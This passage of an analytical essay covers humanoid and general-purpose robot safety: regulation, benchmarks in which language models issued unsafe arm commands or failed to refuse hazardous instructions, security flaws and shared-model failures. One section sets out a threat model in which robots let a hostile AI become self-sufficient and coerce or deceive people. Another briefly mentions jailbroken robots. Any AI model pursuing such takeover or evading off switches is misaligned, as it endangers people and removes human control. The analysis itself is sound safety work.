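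The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Makers will then need an outside body to assess machines in which a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function. This requirement could cover a learned system that spots people and stops the robot, but not necessarily the model that moves the arms. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning once it leaves the factory. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that makes producers strictly liable for defective software and AI. Amendments passed in June delayed some duties under the AI Act to December 2027 or August 2028. In the United States, a product-liability lawyer writing in Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home* finds no coherent set of rules for humanoids in homes.

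These rules will probably delay some uses of robots much more than others. ISO standards are voluntary, but Franklin points out that companies have little choice once customers or regulators demand certification. Agility has sold Digit without a standard for balancing robots by putting it behind barriers, but the barriers limit how many robots a customer can use. In *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal, Agility's chief business officer says that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 enclosure. If those are feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet.

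A cautious customer might therefore wait until 2028 before letting legged robots work among its staff, which is later than people who forecast one to two years expect. In the meantime, it could buy fenced robots or robots on stable wheeled bases. If useful general robots arrive around 2030, the standard should already be in place, so the rules are a weak reason to expect decades of delay.

### Unsafe movements and unsafe instructions

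The clearest warning about general language models comes from tests on real robot arms, which Zhang and colleagues stopped. GPT-6 Astra repeatedly gave unsafe or physically unreasonable commands, some of which damaged the hardware, though nobody was hurt. The researchers kept 33 recorded trials, covering 12 tasks on three types of arm. One trial succeeded completely, four earned partial credit and 28 scored zero. Astra seemed better at interpreting the tasks than at carrying them out safely. The software between the model and the arms rejected targets it could not plan a path to, but did not guarantee that the arms would avoid collisions.

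Leet and colleagues passed every command in their 1,800 real-arm trials through two *guards*, simple programs that can change or reject a movement. One kept each command within the arm's operating limits, for example by reducing a request to open the gripper too wide. The other capped how far an arm could move in a single action, to prevent sudden swings that might break something or hit somebody. The arms and control software differed from Zhang's, so the guards may not be the only reason these tests could continue. Such guards also don't take into account what the robot is holding, so a short, slow movement with a knife would pass both.

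The model would have to recognise that kind of danger, and its record is mixed. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on real arms with four unsafe instructions, 20 times each. One was to stab a baby doll, which four of the models refused in most trials. The others were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster and a lithium power bank in water. No model refused any of these more than once in 20 trials. The models may have learned to refuse requests that sound violent but not to notice fire hazards described in ordinary words.

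*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models in September 2025 on scenarios based on American hospital reports, and found that they understood physical danger better in writing than in video. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified the likely injury from a written description about 92% of the time. On video, GPT-5 scored 40 points lower and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury was off by about three-quarters of a second on average, long enough for a person to walk more than a metre. When the models had to respect a robot's physical limits, such as the weight it could lift, they failed to in 39% to 75% of cases. Newer models have probably improved, but smaller models did worse in the tests, and a robot that must react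 quickly without the cloud is likely to use a small one.

VLAs can complete a task dangerously. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored 24 of them in simulation against rules such as not pressing on anything with more than 200 newtons (about the weight of 20 kg) and not tilting a carried object more than 15 degrees. Fifteen models succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks, yet broke a rule in 18% to 28% of their runs. In simulated kitchens, 38% to 56% of the *successful* runs broke a rule. Many of these violations would be minor, since pushing another object by more than five millimetres counts, and there were no people in the simulations. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a model with a high success rate is safe. They also suggest that training can help, since π0.5 followed the rules in 90.8% of runs on one set of tasks after further training on safety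 ratings, up from 85%.

### Injuries, lawsuits and security flaws

According to Mint, humanoid makers said in July 2026 that they knew of no one seriously injured or killed by a humanoid. In smaller incidents, a humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China, and another danced out of control in a restaurant. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Unitree H1 lost control during testing in July 2025 and damaged equipment. This record is only partly reassuring, because few humanoids have worked closely with people and there is no complete register of their accidents.

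The best-known lawsuit concerns injuries that robots could cause. Robert Gruendel, formerly Figure's head of product safety, says the company dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure "gutted" the safety plan he had shown investors. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims are false. If a court examined the claims, test results that companies rarely publish could become public.

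Security flaws have already affected commercial humanoids. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree models, including two humanoids, that could give an attacker within wireless range full control. A hijacked robot could then spread the attack to other robots nearby. Researchers have also got some robots run by language models to follow instructions the models should have refused.

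An insecure robot is therefore also unsafe, as Autonomy Global's *Connected Robots, Connected Risk* (2026) argues about cloud-connected machines. A fence protects people from a robot arm whether it is hijacked or faulty, but a hijacked humanoid can walk up to people. An owner might also misuse a robot deliberately. Leet and colleagues mention the risk that robots could help malicious people make dangerous chemical or biological agents. A model that often fails to cap a pen would be little help with that now, but models may soon become more dexterous.

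### One model running many machines

Robots from different makers may soon depend on the same few models. Boston Dynamics, for example, uses Google's Gemini Robotics-ER in the inspection software for its four-legged robot Spot to read gauges and judge conditions at industrial sites. Customers have more than 1,500 Spots, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026). If the model misread one type of gauge, every robot that relied on it could make the same mistake.

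Shared errors make accidents larger even when the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose 1,000 robots each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a dangerous failure each day. If the failures are independent, there will be about one a day and hardly ever more than six. If they all come from one fault in a shared model, all 1,000 robots will fail together about once every three years, with no failures in between. A city's ambulances can deal with about one failure a day much more easily than 1,000 at once.

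A shared model also makes repairs faster. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 driverless taxis in June 2026 because a software fault made them ignore road-closure signs, according to The Legal 500. One correction may be enough to fix a whole fleet, whereas human drivers each have to learn from their own mistakes. Operators can reduce the danger of a shared fault by giving each new model to a few robots first and by keeping the emergency controls on separate software. Neither precaution helps much against a fault that appears only in rare conditions, such as a citywide power cut.

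### Whether AI would still need people

Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when AI could become self-sufficient. Self-sufficiency would matter for safety as well as jobs, because AI systems currently need people to run power stations, make chips and replace failed parts. An AI system with harmful goals would therefore have a selfish reason not to kill or disable too many people, since it would soon stop working without them. People could also refuse to maintain it. Robots that could do all this work would remove both protections. This argument assumes that robots would reduce the harm a hostile AI does to itself by attacking people, not that they would make AI hostile.

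One objection is that the protection was never very strong. An AI system could pay, deceive or threaten people into working for it, and it might need only a small part of the population. It could also do enormous harm without planning to survive, for instance if a person told it to. People who accept this objection have reason to worry about dangerous AI well before the robots are ready.

Another objection is that the protection will last a long time. A robot that moves totes brings AI no closer to running a chip factory, and the supply chain depends on rare skills all over the world. This is good reason to think the robots of the next two years won't make AI self-sufficient. The objection is weaker over a longer period, because AI would at first need only enough robots to keep some power stations and computers running while it built more. If robots could make all their own parts and their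 number doubled every year, a million would become about a billion in ten years.

Safety also depends on who controls the robots. If separate companies ran them on different models, with off switches that no AI system could reach, a hostile system could not easily use them all. Companies would have to keep those switches despite commercial pressure, since customers who want robots to work all night unsupervised may find the switches a nuisance. Less dependence on human labor could also help people with bad intentions, because a ruler with enough obedient robots would have less need for the consent of workers and soldiers.

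### Learning from small accidents

Industrial robots became safer partly because engineers studied accidents and changed the rules. This process will work less well for humanoids if their numbers grow faster than people can correct faults.

Suppose a fault causes one serious injury in every 100 million robot-hours. A fleet of 20,000 robots that each work 5,000 hours a year would cause about one such injury a year. If investigators and standards committees then took three years to correct the fault, which is about as long as ISO plans to spend on its new standard, the number of further injuries would depend on the fleet:

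| Size of the fleet after the first injury | Further injuries in three years |
|---|---|
| Stays at 20,000 | 3 |
| Doubles every year | 14 |
| Quadruples every year | 84 |

If a software update fixed the fault in three months, there would be only about one more injury, even in the fastest growth scenario. Fast growth is therefore much more dangerous when the fault is in the legs or hands, or when nobody can agree on the cause. Legal cases can be slow too. *Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot* (2026) reports a lawsuit over a 2023 accident.

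There is still a case for deploying robots early. Today's robots are few, slow and often behind barriers, so their mistakes tend to be small. If companies waited until AI was far more capable and then deployed millions of robots at once, the first accidents could be much worse. A software update could create a similar risk without new factories by giving existing robots new abilities overnight, as Isola imagines. Their owners would have no experience with the new behaviour, even after years of using the hardware.

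It would probably be safest for companies to start deploying robots early, expand slowly, and report falls and near misses as well as injuries. The one-to-two-year forecasts leave little time for this if production surges as soon as robots become useful. ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years, so a deployment that took 20 years would allow at least four reviews of each. But people learn from small accidents mainly about dangers that can occur on a small scale, such as falls and crushed fingers. There may be no such warning before a fleet is hijacked or a fault shared by a million robots appears, so companies would have to test for those dangers before the robots are widespread.
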